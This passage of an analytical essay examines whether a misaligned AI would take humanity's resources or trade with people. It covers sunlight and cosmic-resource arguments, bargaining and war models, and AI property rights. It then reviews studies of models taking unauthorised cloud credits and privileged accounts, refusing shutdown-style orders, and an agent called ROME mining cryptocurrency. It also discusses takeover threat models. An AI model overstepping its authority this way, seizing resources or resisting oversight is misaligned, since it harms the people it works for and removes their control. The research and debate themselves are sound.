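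| Logarithmic: log₂ x | 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of what a doubling of its supply is worth | Yes |
| Levelling off: x/(x + K) | About 2 × 10⁻²³ of the highest possible score | Yes |
| Satiable: the smaller of x and K | Nothing | No |

Diminishing returns affect whether an agent takes the light only if it also has some reason not to, such as the effort of closing the gap or a slight concern for the people below. The logarithmic agent values each doubling equally, however much it already has, so it always wants more. Relative to the value of a doubling, it loses slightly more than the linear agent by giving up the light. The agent whose utility levels off has far less to lose, but if it is a strict maximiser, it will still take the light for any gain at all.

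The satiable agent has no use for a Dyson sphere, so it is the best case for the abundance objection. But a limit on how much an agent wants does not determine where the agent gets it. Twenty terawatts is a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, but if the agent took over existing power stations instead of building solar panels, there would be hardly anything left for people. The objection also holds only if the agent counts its goal as achieved and stops checking, whereas Bostrom's maker of 32 paperclips would keep checking.

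### Would AI systems stop at enough?

Yudkowsky considers the hope that superintelligences might be easygoing and stop after using a few gigawatts. His simplest answer is that developers would not settle for such an AI. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would regard it as a failure and build another. Similarly, some people retire after making a million dollars, but those who keep going end up with most of the money.

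Yudkowsky also argues that persistence comes with ability. The chess engine Stockfish tries to win or keep every pawn because that usually helps it win the game. Somebody could build a version that gave away a pawn or two when it was sure to win, but that would take an extra mechanism. Similarly, he expects companies that train AI systems to cure cancer to get systems that don't easily give up.

This argument gives more reason to expect an AI to work hard at a task than to expect it to want ever more resources. A surgeon may try everything she can during an operation and then go home. If a company trains an AI to finish hard tasks within a budget, the AI may likewise learn to work hard at each one and stop when it is done. Yudkowsky replies that an agent that wants only a good enough result might build a less restrained agent to get it, since that could be the way that takes the least effort.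 This is possible, but it assumes that the first agent doesn't care what the second would do afterwards.

His other technical argument is that an AI's utility function may have a hundred parts, and that one of them would probably call for more energy without end. Suppose that each part has a 2 per cent chance of being open-ended, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is open-ended is then

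1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

A similar calculation could make people safer. If an AI has a hundred unplanned preferences, one of them might favour leaving people alone, and even a weak one would be enough, because the AI would give up so little by leaving them the light. The main reply to Yudkowsky starts from roughly this argument.

### Very slight concern for people

In a comment under Soares's post, another alignment researcher, Paul Christiano, guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion of its resources. He thought the main disadvantage to the AI of keeping the Earth habitable would be delay, since industrialising as fast as possible would wreck the climate as a by-product. Avoiding this might delay the AI by about a month.

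Rapid industrial growth would be dangerous even if nobody wanted the sunlight, because industry gives off heat. If energy use on the Earth doubled every year from 20 terawatts, with the new supply coming from fusion or from power beamed down from space, industry would give off about 20,000 terawatts of heat after ten years. That is a sixth as much as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. By a rough estimate, it would warm the surface by about ten degrees Celsius, before counting melted ice or changes in cloud cover. Ten years is long by the standards of some forecasts, but the warming depends mostly on the number of doublings rather than on how long each one takes.

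Christiano argued that because a month's delay would lose an AI so little, even a tiny preference about people would matter more than the resources gained by killing them. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment and honouring gods they don't believe in. He knew of no plausible account of an AI's psychology that would justify being confident that it would not care about people at all. But an AI that mildly disliked having people around would have a reason to kill them even if it gained no resources by doing so.

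Soares had already answered in his post that making an AI care about people even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as the entire alignment problem. In the comments, he said he thought it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling people, but he expected it to build an improved imitation rather than preserve the originals. People who value nature, for example, might preserve it but change it a great deal to end the suffering of wild animals.

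*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, develops this answer by arguing that slight concern is not enough unless it is concern for the right thing. An AI that had all of humanity's values at a low weight might devote a billionth of the universe to a good human future. An AI that had only some of those values might grant people any wish without safeguards, until somebody wished for the end of the world. It might also count every living thing as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, which outnumber every other kind of animal.

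These examples are stronger evidence against a good future than against human survival. In one, an AI governs people forever by the values of the 2020s, which might be stifling but would leave them alive. Leaving people alone also requires less understanding than making them happy. Another commenter under Soares's post suggested that training on human culture might give an AI some respect for the boundaries of beings that already exist. Such an AI would never create people, but it would avoid harming existing ones, and it could do this without knowing what they ought to want.

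But an agent that cared only slightly about people would look for ways to satisfy that concern with few resources. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about two parts in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output. Growing their food under lamps would take more, but if one per cent of the power ended up as food, the total would be about a two-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An AI that cared only whether people were alive could therefore move them indoors and take the sunlight, unless moving them used more resources than it gained from the light. People would keep the sky and the oceans only if the AI also cared about what they want.

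Christiano still thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people. He thought three other reasons for this were more likely than total indifference. AI systems at war with one another might need to grab resources quickly, because being a few days ahead could decide who got most of the universe. Weak systems might kill people, or carry out threats against them, while taking over. And an AI might have a particular use for the Earth, or be too impatient to accept even a short delay. In the first case, time pressure makes the Earth's resources scarce, however much there is elsewhere.

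Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, gave rough odds in the same comments for what would happen if misaligned AI took over. He first estimated a 50 per cent chance that it would kill more than 99 per cent of people. He later lowered this to about 20 per cent, with a 40 per cent chance that it would kill more than half. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* similarly says that large numbers of deaths are likely but literal extinction is unlikely, though it calls the subject very speculative. These figures are personal judgements that nobody can check against past takeovers. They show that someone can think Yudkowsky is right about an indifferent AI and still doubt that a real one would kill everybody.

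### Keeping the Earth and losing the stars

Besides what people need to live, AI systems and people might also compete for cosmic resources, the matter and energy beyond the Earth that a spacefaring civilisation could reach. People could win one of these contests and lose the other, for example by keeping the Earth and all its sunlight while AI systems claimed everything else.

Armstrong and Sandberg argue in *Eternity in six hours* that a civilisation that had spread across the stars could launch a project to colonise the entire reachable universe with modest amounts of energy and resources, and that humanity could probably do so in the foreseeable future. If they are right, whoever controls one solar system could go on to claim billions of galaxies. The Earth receives 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, which is about 4.5 parts in 10²¹ of the light from a single galaxy of 100 billion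 stars like the Sun.

On this scale, time costs an agent far more than sunlight does. The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies permanently out of reach. The region that a traveller setting out today could ever reach, at nearly the speed of light, has a radius of about 16 billion light-years in today's distances, and the radius shrinks by about one light-year a year. Since volume grows with the cube of the radius, the share lost each year is about

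3 / 16,000,000,000 ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or one part in five billion. A month's delay costs about one part in 64 billion, which lies within the range that Christiano guessed. This is tiny as a fraction, but it is still billions of times the cost of the Earth's sunlight when both are measured against a whole galaxy or more. An AI that gave people no weight at all would resent neither cost, but it would avoid both.

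In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom examined what humanity loses by delaying the settlement of space. Each year of delay forgoes a vast number of possible lives, but he concluded that a utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, should care much more about safety than speed. Delay loses only a small part of the future that extinction would destroy, so reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

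An AI whose goals extended across the universe could reason in the same way, which might make it patient. By the estimate above, it should accept a year's delay if that lowered its chance of total failure by more than one part in five billion. It could leave the Earth until last without losing much. But the same reasoning makes even a very small threat from people worth removing, and Soares suggests that people could pose such a threat because, having built one superintelligence, they could build another. That conflict would be over control rather than resources.

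Suppose, then, that the AI is friendly enough to leave people the Earth and strong enough to prevent them from expanding. People would have enough to live on for a very long time, and would lose something only if they wanted more. Most people have never wanted a galaxy, and a safe and prosperous Earth might be enough for someone whose wants can be satisfied. But humanity's wants could grow as its abilities do, and some people already hope that their descendants will settle other stars. Without an agreement on how to divide space, those descendants might find that AI systems were already using every nearby star.

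For Yudkowsky and Soares this would be a terrible outcome. If Anyone Builds It describes it as humanity living in a terrarium when it could have filled the stars with life. In the comments under his post, Soares said he had not thought much about whether a few people might survive somewhere, because he was mostly concerned with the future of the universe. Carl Shulman, a researcher who largely agreed with Christiano, objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed. So if someone warns that AI will probably kill everyone, and partly means that humanity will lose the chance to settle the stars, listeners may be frightened of something that the speaker's own argument does not make likely.

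## Would AI trade with people or take from them?

An AI that gave no weight to people's interests might still leave them their land and power stations, because it would gain more from trade than from theft. Similarly, a grocer doesn't have to love her customers to prefer selling them food to burgling their houses, since burglary is risky and would lose her their business. Premise 6 is the opposing claim that AI systems would do better by taking the resources than by trading for them or doing without. Whether that is true depends mostly on what people could offer an AI and how a fight would probably end.

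### How far do the two sides' interests conflict?

Turner's measure of power, the average reward an agent could get across the goals it might have, treats everyone else as part of the scenery. Stavrianos and Turner (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, extend it to games with several players. A player's power is now the most it could expect to get if all the others kept to their current strategies. If *t* is the player's goal, *a* its action and σ the strategies of the others, then

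Power = E over t [ max over a of E(reward | t, a, σ) ].

Their theorem covers constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total, *c*. The players' powers add up to at least *c*, and to exactly *c* only when every player is making the best possible response to the others. In chess, for example, *c* is 1 if a win scores 1, a loss scores 0 and a draw counts as a win for Black. If two beginners play badly enough, either could win by replying perfectly to the other's moves, so each has a power of 1 and the total is 2. Between two players who never make a mistake, the total is 1. As players improve, they make fewer mistakes for their opponents to exploit, and power becomes scarcer.

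A follow-up post, *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, starts from the broader idea that unaligned agents will eventually compete for power as they become more capable. The theorem supports this only for games where one player's gain is always another's loss. Trade is the standard example of a game where both players can gain, so we can't use the theorem to predict whether an AI would trade.

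Experiments can test the more interesting case, in which the two sides' goals are unrelated. Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, put two agents on a grid, H for a human and A for an AI. Every combination of positions gives each agent a random reward between 0 and 1, and H's rewards are unrelated to A's. H learns first, while A moves at random. Harris and Suo then freeze H's behaviour and let A learn the best response to it, because they expect a powerful AI to learn much faster than people do. They repeat this for many pairs of goals, then calculate how much power each agent has in every combination of positions.

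The result is a correlation between the two agents' powers. A correlation of 1 would mean the agents agree completely about which positions are good, and −1 would mean they disagree completely. On a nine-cell grid, the correlation was about −0.5 even though the agents' goals were unrelated. It rose to 1 when the goals were identical. When Harris and Suo tested goals between these two cases, the agents' powers were negatively correlated until the correlation between their rewards reached about 0.2.

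They then moved the agents to a 31-cell maze and varied how far ahead the agents looked, which depends on the discount factor γ, and whether both could stand in the same cell.

| Agents | Can share a cell | Cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

When the agents could no longer share a cell, the short-sighted pair became less opposed. Each now did badly when the other stood next to it, so both benefited from keeping apart. The far-sighted pair became more opposed, because A could trap H in a dead-end corridor, and A had the most power in exactly the positions where it could do so. Harris and Suo noticed that this advantage appeared fairly suddenly once γ rose above about 0.9.

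These experiments are good evidence that agents can get in each other's way without having opposed goals. They are weaker evidence about competition for resources, because nothing in the maze runs out. The agents interfere with each other because each one's reward depends on where both of them are standing. H also can't change its behaviour once A has learned to exploit it, or offer A a deal. The correlations are well above −1, so a deal could benefit both agents.

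### What people could offer

Around the time Omohundro described the basic AI drives, J. Storrs Hall and Mark Waser, who wrote about machine ethics, argued that intelligent machines would often have reason to cooperate. On this view, cooperation is also a convergent means, because an agent with almost any goal can achieve more with help.

Trade can benefit both AI systems and people even if the AI systems do everything better. The theory of comparative advantage explains why. Suppose that in an hour an AI can design 50 machine parts or sort 20 crates, while a man can design one part or sort ten crates. The AI is better at both. But to sort ten crates itself, it would have to spend half an hour, in which it could have designed 25 parts. If it gives the man ten parts in exchange for sorting them, it ends up 15 parts better off, and he gets ten parts instead of the one he could have designed.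 Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), use this reasoning to predict that people will have something to sell for much longer than many expect. They add that people may stay better than AI at some valuable activities for a while.

Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, has argued that very rapid growth gives everyone more reason to cooperate, because the gains to be shared are much larger than what the parties have now. Suppose that an AI and people each have 100 units today, and growth will raise the total to 10,000. The AI can accept half of that, or it can fight and end up with either all 10,000 or its original 100. If it values every unit equally, it should fight if its chance of winning is above about one half. If it values each doubling equally, it should fight only if its chance is above 85 per cent. Drexler's argument therefore works best for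 agents that care less and less about each extra unit, which excludes an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible.

### An acre of land

Comparative advantage shows that two parties can both gain from trade, but not that either will gain enough to live on. Suppose that in a year an acre of land can either feed one person or, covered with solar panels, yield 100 units of output to an AI. If a year of that person's work adds only 10 units to what the AI produces, the AI gains more by using the acre for solar panels than by feeding the person in exchange for work.

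If AI systems bid against one another for land, the rent will rise to 100 units an acre. A woman who owns no land can earn at most 10 units, enough to rent a tenth of an acre, which will feed her for about five weeks. Although she and the AI both gain from her job, as the theory predicts, she still starves.

Her neighbour owns two acres. He grows his food on one and rents out the other, so he has 100 units to spend even if he never works. If he owned a hundred acres, the same AI systems that priced the woman out of the market would make him very rich. They have the same skills and face the same technology. They differ only in his legal claim to land, which is useful only if somebody enforces it.

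The AI has little reason of its own to respect that claim. If it rents an acre for 100 units and gets 100 units from it, it breaks even on the land, and the most it can gain from the owner's work is 10. If it seizes the acre, it keeps all 100. So an indifferent AI would do better by seizing the land unless doing so used up more than 90 units. It also wouldn't feed a landless worker for her labour, because the acre that feeds her is worth ten times what she adds.

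Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, has similarly argued that wages might fall below what a person needs to survive, because developers could copy AI workers much faster than anybody could add land and the other things that make labour productive. This is compatible with the theory of comparative advantage, which implies only that there is some wage at which both sides gain.

Better technology could prevent such a fall if it increased the food an acre produces by more than it increased the acre's value to an AI. If an acre could feed a hundred people and was still worth only 100 units to an AI, food for one person would cost a single unit, and the landless woman could live comfortably. If the AI's use of the land also improved a hundredfold, food for one person would cost 100 units again. Low wages also wouldn't make everyone poor, since people can live on rent, shares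 or public benefits, but an AI would have to respect those claims, or somebody would have to make it respect them.

### Would AI treat people as people treat ants?

People who doubt that AI would trade with humanity often point out that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, agrees that we don't, but rejects the usual explanation that ants have nothing people want, and that people could just take it if they did. Ants could do plenty of useful work, such as clearing pipes, chasing insects off crops or mending cracks in places too small for a hand, but nobody can force them to do it.

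Grace estimates what it would cost to hire ants to clean. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, so sugar for them might cost $3, and perhaps $5 would tempt them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants takes weeks to strip a carcass. If it strips a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot in three weeks, it moves about 70 grams a day, which is probably more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. A person doing light cleaning costs around $35 an hour. The ants would cost much less, and in her view the only reason people don't hire them is that nobody can tell the ants what the job is or what it pays.

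This obstacle doesn't apply to AI systems, because they can talk to people. An AI might have many concepts that people could never grasp, but Grace points out that simple deals don't need them. Ants, for example, would benefit a great deal from understanding "go over there and we won't kill you".

That deal is valuable to the ants only if they would otherwise die. People who accepted a similar offer from an AI would survive but lose their land, which would be a trade in much the same sense as handing over a wallet to a man with a knife. Working for the AI would be better, but Grace concedes that ants have an advantage here, because they can do many things that people can't, whereas AI systems may eventually do everything that people can. She thinks people might still have niche uses for some time after AI becomes very powerful. Horses may be a better guide than ants to what happens after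 that. They followed instructions well, but farmers still kept far fewer of them once there were tractors.

### Why fight when both sides could do better?

Trade with people may therefore be worth less to a strong AI than what those people own. But fighting destroys things, so even enemies can gain from bargaining. The political scientist James Fearon set out the standard model of this in 1995 to explain why states go to war at all, given how much war destroys. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies the model to AI systems roughly as powerful as humanity.

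Suppose an AI and people want the same 100 units of resources. The AI would win a fight with probability 0.9, the winner would take everything, and fighting would destroy 5 units of each side's resources. The AI can then expect 90 − 5 = 85 units from fighting, and people can expect 10 − 5 = 5. Both sides do better than fighting under any agreement that gives the AI between 85 and 95 units. The range is 10 units wide because an agreement saves the 10 units that a fight would destroy.

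Goldstein's version of the model has the war destroy a proportion *d* of the resources. If *p* is the AI's chance of winning, it expects p(1 − d) from a war and people expect (1 − p)(1 − d). The AI's share in an acceptable agreement therefore lies between

p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d),

a range whose width is exactly *d*. Some peaceful agreement is always better for both sides, provided that war destroys anything at all.

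In the model, each side gets roughly what it could win by force, whether or not that is fair, so a weak party can live in peace and own almost nothing.

| AI's chance of winning | Cost of fighting to each side | What the AI gets | What people get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 45 to 55 | 45 to 55 |
| 90% | 5 | 85 to 95 | 5 to 15 |
| 99% | 1 | 98 to 100 | 0 to 2 |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 99.89 to 99.91 | 0.09 to 0.11 |

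Whether a tenth of a unit is a disaster depends on what the two sides are dividing. If the 100 units are the Sun's whole output, a tenth of a unit is about two million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If the 100 units are the Earth's land, eight billion people would have to live on an area about the size of Bangladesh.

The bottom row comes close to what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for an agent to take over the world. As the AI's chance of winning approaches certainty and its losses approach zero, there is less and less to bargain over, and the model predicts that people will get nothing. Goldstein accepts this limit and restricts his analysis to a wide middle range of abilities, because models of strategic conflict don't apply to someone stepping on an anthill. A commenter on the LessWrong post introducing his paper thought this left out the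 main danger, which was more like a hurricane or an asteroid than a rival anyone could negotiate with.

Whether any AI will gain such an advantage depends largely on how quickly it improves and whether others keep up. Several AI systems of similar strength might restrain one another, as rival states sometimes do. That wouldn't necessarily help people, because the systems could avoid a war among themselves by agreeing on how to divide what people own.

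### Why bargains fail

States do go to war, so something in the simple model must be wrong. One explanation is that the two sides disagree about their chances of winning. Suppose the AI puts its chance at 95 per cent and people put theirs at 30 per cent. With the same costs as before, the AI won't settle for less than 90 units and people won't settle for less than 25. Together they require at least 115 units, but there are only 100, so no agreement satisfies both.

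Goldstein thinks disagreements of this kind are unusually likely between people and AI. Nobody knows how to convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a war, and there would be no earlier wars of the same kind to learn from. AI systems can also behave unpredictably in situations unlike their training. He admits that these points show only that the outcome would be hard to predict, perhaps equally hard for both sides. But people and AI systems might also analyse the same evidence in very different ways. Some people might assume that an AI could never be more than a docile servant, so they would put their own chance of winning at 100 per cent and see nothing to negotiate.

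Neither side can rely on what the other says about its own strength, because each gains by appearing stronger than it is. Proving a strength can also destroy it. If an AI demonstrated that it could shut down the electricity grid by exploiting a software flaw, engineers would fix the flaw.

Even with perfect information, bargains can fail because one side can't be trusted to keep its promise. Suppose the two sides have 100 units to divide this year and another 100 next year, and whoever wins a war this year gets both. The AI has a 30 per cent chance of winning now, and it will have a 90 per cent chance next year. If people fight now, they can expect

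0.7 × 200 − 5 = 135 units.

If people keep the peace, the most they can get this year is all 100 units. Next year the AI will be strong enough that they can't expect more than 15, for a total of 115, so they attack. Yet both sides would prefer some agreements to war, such as one that gives people 140 units over the two years and the AI 60. The AI can expect only 55 from a war. It could promise to accept 60, but by next year it would have no reason to keep the promise.

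In this example people start the war because of what the AI will be able to take from them later, although it has taken nothing yet. Goldstein compares this to Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to keep Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. If the AI expected such an attack, it might strike first.

A slower shift in power is less dangerous. If the AI's chance of winning rose only to 50 per cent, people could take 90 units this year and expect about 50 next year, which is better than war for both sides. This is why Goldstein is most worried about sudden improvements. He says they might happen because a model acquires an ability abruptly as developers train it with more data and computing power, or because AI systems help to build better ones. One of his remedies is a cap on how quickly AI capabilities grow.

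Some disputes are hard to settle because the settlement itself would shift power. In 1967 Israel and its neighbours couldn't easily divide the Golan Heights, since whoever held the high ground would have the advantage in the next war. An AI and people would face a similar problem in deciding whether the AI should have an off-switch, because whichever side gave way would be weaker in every later negotiation. An AI's freedom to improve itself raises the same problem, and Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on it because even limited self-improvement shifts some power.

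Goldstein also worries that a war between people and AI would be hard to contain. States at war have often respected limits, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians, because each side has something similar to lose. AI systems may have no civilians or cities, and their data centres may stand in the middle of human cities. Goldstein borrows an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, who proposed in 1955 that states publish price lists for acts of war. On such a list, each human city might be matched with a particular cluster of computers. Goldstein also suggests giving AI systems a territory, such as Antarctica, so that there would be a border to respect.

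### Property and contracts for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein propose a more everyday remedy, which is to give AI systems the legal right to own property, make contracts and sue people who wrong them. Corporations already have these rights, and they argue that extending them to capable AI systems would make people safer. They don't base their argument on the AI's welfare.

The argument starts with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off at peace. People would want to switch off an AI whose goals they didn't share, because it would use up resources to produce things they didn't value. The AI would have reason to resist, which would give people more reason to switch it off quickly.

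The following illustrative payoffs show how trade could change this. Suppose each side gets 50 if both are peaceful and 20 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 70 and the other gets nothing. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Now suppose peaceful trade adds 30 to each side's payoff.

| | The other side is peaceful | The other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful, without trade | 50 | 0 |
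| Peaceful, with trade | 80 | 0 |
| Attack | 70 | 20 |

With trade, each side does best to keep the peace if the other does, but it still does best to attack if the other attacks. On these numbers, each side should keep the peace only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do the same, and trade alone doesn't give it that confidence.

Salib and Goldstein don't think a treaty between AI and people not to destroy each other would work, because after a breach there might be nobody left to sue. They also doubt that giving AI a right not to be switched off would be enough on its own. People couldn't credibly promise to honour it, and it would benefit the AI only at people's expense. Contracts for small exchanges are easier to enforce. For example, people might supply computing power in exchange for a cure for some kind of cancer. Each deal would leave both sides a little richer,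 and the prospect of many more would give them a reason to keep the peace.

The proposal would also give AI systems something to lose. If an AI expects people to switch it off anyway, a threat of punishment adds no deterrent. Once it has money and a legal way to pursue its goals, a court can fine it.

Salib and Goldstein compare the long-run returns from trade with the gains from attacking now, but stolen resources also keep producing returns. If an AI would gain 10 units a year by trading with a landowner and 100 units a year by taking the land, patience makes theft more attractive. Their argument is strongest for an AI that still depends on people to run its power stations and build its chips, because it would lose far more than 10 units a year if trade stopped. The argument gets weaker as machines take over that work.

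Corporations are also an imperfect precedent. A company can act only through people, whom the state can send to prison, and it can't easily outfight the state that enforces its contracts. Salib and Goldstein limit their analysis to AI systems of moderate power. But if people expect those systems to become much more powerful, the problem of shifting power returns, since an AI that respects property today may have no reason to respect it in twenty years. Salib and Goldstein would prefer the law to delay powerful AI agents until developers can make them reliably safe, but they doubt such a ban would work worldwide.

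AI systems might also end up with most of the world's resources without breaking any law. Suppose they start with 1 per cent of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 20 per cent a year while people's grows by 5 per cent. After about 34 years they would own half. People would be more than five times as rich as at the start, so they might not mind, unless they needed something whose supply hadn't grown, such as land. Salib and Goldstein reply to such worries that giving AI systems rights makes regulation possible, because the law could then punish an AI for making itself too powerful. A government could also tax what AI systems own and share the proceeds, as long as it was strong enough to collect the tax.

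## Do today's AI systems seek resources they were not given?

Arguments about ideal agents can't show how an actual AI system will behave. Developers now give language models tools, budgets and hours of unsupervised work, so researchers can check whether the models take resources that nobody gave them.

A case supports the instrumental convergence thesis only if a system takes a resource it had no permission to use, takes it because it helps with the task, and does so without anyone telling it to. A removal crew that borrows a neighbour's trolley without asking, because the piano is heavy, behaves as the thesis predicts. The case would not support the thesis if their boss had told them to grab whatever they could find, or if they were acting out a scene from a film about thieves. It also wouldn't if customers had tipped them so often for using trolleys that they now fetch one even for light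 loads, or if the neighbour had left a note on the trolley that seemed to let anyone use it.

An AI system that takes resources it was not given may be following its prompt, continuing a story like those in its training data, repeating something that training rewarded, or responding to a badly designed test. Researchers can separate some of these explanations by changing one thing at a time. If the system leaves a resource alone when it wouldn't help with the task, it probably takes it at other times because it is useful. Habits are the hardest explanation to rule out. Training rewards systems for finishing tasks, and a habit of taking whatever finishes the task looks much like reasoning from ends to means and deprives others of the same resources.

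### What models write about imaginary situations

In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Their benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks of six kinds: avoiding shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deceiving people. None is about gathering money or energy. Self-copying comes closest, because copies need computers to run on.

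Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave these tasks to a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 points in its training. A second model judged whether each answer contained reasoning of the relevant kind. It flagged 19 of the 76 answers after OLMo learned from worked examples, and 29 after further training on preferences between answers. The developers then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other problems with checkable solutions. The number of flagged answers peaked at 35 early in this stage and fell to 9 by the end. If reinforcement learning steadily encouraged instrumental goals, the number should have kept rising.

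The size of these changes is uncertain. A second judge agreed with the first on 69 per cent of answers on average, but on only 55 per cent at the peak, which is not much better than a coin toss. Alparslan and colleagues also cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens, or very roughly 750 words. If later versions of the model reasoned at greater length, some of their answers may have been cut off before they included anything the judge would flag.

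The wording of the prompt can matter far more than the stage of training. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026), a short instruction at the end of the prompt shifted the share of flagged answers by up to 79 percentage points. One model's share was about 82 per cent when the instruction encouraged instrumental behaviour and about 3 per cent when it discouraged it. That model seems mostly to have been following the instruction. What a model writes about an imaginary situation is also weak evidence of what it would do with access to someone else's money.

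### Credits that belonged to another team

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven ordinary office jobs on a simulated computer. Each job had an approved method and a shortcut. In one job, a model could move cloud credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, it could run its work on a more privileged account it had not been assigned. The other shortcuts included overriding maintenance controls and interfering with a scheduled shutdown. The study scored the models on what they had done to the files and accounts, not on another model's opinion of their answers.

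The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Each job came in eight versions. The counts in the table were calculated from the totals and differences that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report.

| Version of the job | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, approved method works | 4 | 1.9% |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 | 2.9% |
| The same, but with vague rules | 14 | 6.7% |
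| The same, with critical stakes | 4 | 1.9% |
| The same, with critical stakes and "existential" framing | 3 | 1.4% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, approved method blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

When the models had permission, they took the shortcut 17 times if it helped with the job and once if it didn't. If they had been imitating stories about thieving machines, or grabbing things out of fixed habit, the two numbers would probably have been similar. This is good evidence that the shortcut's usefulness matters. The last row shows that it can matter even when the rules forbid the shortcut, because the models broke the rules most often when there was no other way to finish. Telling them that the job was critical made no difference.

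Eighteen of the 86 cases come from versions that permitted the shortcut, so they don't count as unauthorised. The other versions produced 68 cases in 1,260 runs, still about 5 per cent. A simple misunderstanding seems unlikely in most cases. A review of the 86 cases found that 83 were attempts to complete the task. In 74 of these the model had tried the approved method first, and in 69 it had opened a document that set out the limits. However, AI models did most of the reviewing, and nobody has checked their classifications against human judgement.

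In one pair of runs, two models faced the same problem. A team had overspent its cloud budget and was still 500 credits short after every approved saving. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, moved 500 credits from another team and noted that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. GLM-5.1 took exactly the amount it needed, as in Sharadin's example of taking a dollar to the corner shop to buy gum.

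Two Gemini models account for 57 of the 86 cases. The other eight models took the shortcut in 2.2 per cent of their runs, and two of them, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, never took it in 168 runs each. Even if those runs were independent, a model with a true rate of 1.8 per cent would have about a one in twenty chance of showing no cases. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are hardly less capable than the others, so the differences between models still suggest that training affects whether a model breaks rules to finish a job.

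### Taking more than the task needs

GLM-5.1 needed the credits to finish its job. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) looked for models that took more than they needed. They had seven models manage a simulated Linux computer in runs of ten tasks, for a total of 2,800 tasks. An AI judge flagged power-seeking in 51 tasks, and human reviewers agreed on 40. After correcting for the judge's mistakes, Azarm and colleagues estimated power-seeking rates between zero and about 5.6 per cent, depending on the model. Judges that looked only for resource acquisition gave an average score of 0.87 per cent.

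Some of these cases were ordinary errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, partly because it could see the names of later tasks and began working on them before it had received the instructions. Starting early like this probably isn't an attempt to gain power.

The low rates also depend on the judges' standards. GPT-5-mini, for example, scored 3.7 per cent for resource acquisition but only 0.8 per cent for power-seeking of any kind, which is supposed to include resource acquisition. When the researchers explicitly told a model to acquire privileges and resist being stopped, the judge flagged all 40 runs. This shows that the judge can detect blatant cases, but it is weaker evidence that the judge can detect subtle ones.

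In another part of the experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 refused between 60 and 70 per cent of emergency orders to abandon its task. This is hardly evidence that it wanted to keep running, although it looks like resistance to oversight. Its stated reason was that the orders were probably fraudulent, since they arrived as ordinary user messages and not through the more trusted channel that carried its original instructions. That suspicion was mistaken, as the researchers had no way to use the trusted channel in the middle of a conversation.

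*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) reports a much higher figure. Four models went beyond what their users had authorised in 19.2 per cent of 6,864 runs. This figure covers oversteps of every kind, not just resource-seeking, and the situations were designed to tempt the models. Ordinary pressures led to more oversteps than malicious instructions planted by a third party, which is consistent with models exceeding their authority while trying to complete a task.

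### ROME and the cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes a more puzzling case, which occurred by accident. A team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba was training ROME, an AI agent for programming and similar work. ROME used some of the processors provided for its training to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing computations that earn digital money. It also opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. When a firewall detected suspicious traffic from the training servers, the team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder, but the alerts kept coming when ROME was running code.

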